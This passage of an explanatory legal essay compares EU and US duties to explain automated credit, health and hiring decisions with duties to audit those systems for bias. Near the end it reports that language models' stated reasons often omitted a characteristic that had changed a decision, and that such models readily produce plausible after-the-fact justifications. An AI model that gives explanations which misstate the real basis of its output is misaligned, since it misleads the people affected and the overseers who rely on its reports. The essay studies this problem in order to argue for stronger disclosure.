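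A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Eric Loomis did not have access to such a procedure in Wisconsin.

Telling the refused woman "with an income of 64 you would have scored 50" would probably meet much of the Court's standard, and it is more useful than the American letter. But the right covers the logic applied to her own data, so it doesn't entitle her to the approval rates for men and women.

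The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if an officer approves each score. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and have a person review the decision. The directive bans discrimination in a separate article.

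EU equality law also forbids neutral practices that put one sex at a particular disadvantage in access to services, including financial services, unless the provider can justify them. The 60% and 39% figures would in principle be good evidence for a claim under this rule, but such figures are hard to get. In Meister (C-415/10, 2012), an employment case, the Court held that a rejected applicant who suspected discrimination had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

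The AI Act separates the duty to explain a decision from the duty to address bias most clearly, because it gives them to different organisations. It classes most software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 10, the company that developed the system must examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to reduce them. EU legislators have postponed the high-risk duties, including the duty on data bias, to 2 December 2027.

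A lender could satisfy Article 86 while using a system whose developer had neglected Article 10. The woman who was refused would have no way of telling, because the Act does not entitle her to the results of the developer's bias checks. She depends on a regulator to examine them.

### Health care

In the United States, a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

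The duty to look for such inputs would not have helped a hospital find the racial bias in the cost-predicting software, because race was not an input. The general ban on discrimination might have applied, but someone would have had to find the bias first.

The other rule requires developers of certified health record software to give users information about its predictive tools, such as their intended use, their training data and how the developers tested them for validity and fairness. A doctor can learn from this that nobody has tested a score on patients like hers, but not why one patient's score is low, because the information describes the tool as a whole.

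Both duties could change. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the gender identity parts of the Section 1557 rule but left the part about decision tools in place. In December 2025 the health department proposed to stop requiring developers to supply this information about predictive tools. Hospitals and developers should check the current text before relying on either rule.

### Published audits in New York City

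Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required fairness tests of the automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool, but the law gives rejected candidates no right to know why the tool scored them badly.

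The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.65 and keep using the tool, though candidates might cite the figure in a lawsuit under other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for only 18 and notices to candidates for only 13. No one can say how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgment or count heavily in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may have concluded that it didn't need one.

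Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### What each duty lets a person prove

| Duty | What the person gets | What it can help her prove |
|---|---|---|
| US notice of reasons | The main factors behind a refusal | That the lender relied on a forbidden or irrelevant factor, or gave inadequate reasons |
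| Colorado's AI law | The data behind a refusal | That the lender used a wrong value |
| GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive | An account of how the system used her data, and in credit cases a human review | That different data would have changed the result, or that the system misjudged her circumstances |
| Disparate impact law on housing and in some states | No figures automatically, but a claim in which she can seek them | That a neutral rule disadvantages her group without sufficient justification |
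| AI Act duty on data bias | Nothing directly | Little by herself, though a regulator can check whether the developer looked for bias |
| New York City's audits | Selection rates and impact ratios | That a tool selects her group less often, but not that it rejected her for that reason |

A person who wants to show both that she was wrongly refused and that the system is unfair to her group will usually need more than one of these.

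### Does the law need explanations at all?

In the August 2026 article comparing models with judges, Górski concludes that the law needs justifications, which even accurate technical explanations don't provide. American credit law gives some support to this criticism. A lender that refuses someone a loan because of the age of her car must tell her so, but need not explain why a car's age is a good reason to refuse anyone. The old disparate impact standard came closer to requiring a justification, because once the applicant had shown a disparity, the lender had to show a business need.

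The best reply is that a justification is of little use if the reasons it gives played no part in the decision. The invented lender could justify almost any refusal by citing something in the file that makes it sound prudent. Language models can easily write such justifications, and in the tests described earlier, their stated reasons often left out a characteristic that had changed the decision. Requiring lenders to state the factors they actually scored makes it harder for them to replace the real reasons with better-sounding ones.

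The comparison with judges also has limits. If a judge gives good reasons but was secretly influenced by something else, an appeal court can still test whether those reasons support the result in that case. A scoring formula applies the same hidden factor to thousands of people, most of whom will never appeal, so it is more important to know what the factor is.

Górski seems right that an explanation is not enough, but wrong if the conclusion is that the law can do without one. To justify refusing the woman with an income of 52 and 8 years of credit history, the lender would have to show that these facts produced her score, that people with similar records repay too rarely, and that its cut-off is reasonable. Her notice covers only part of the first point. The evidence for the second is in the lender's repayment records, which the lender does not have to show her when it refuses the loan.
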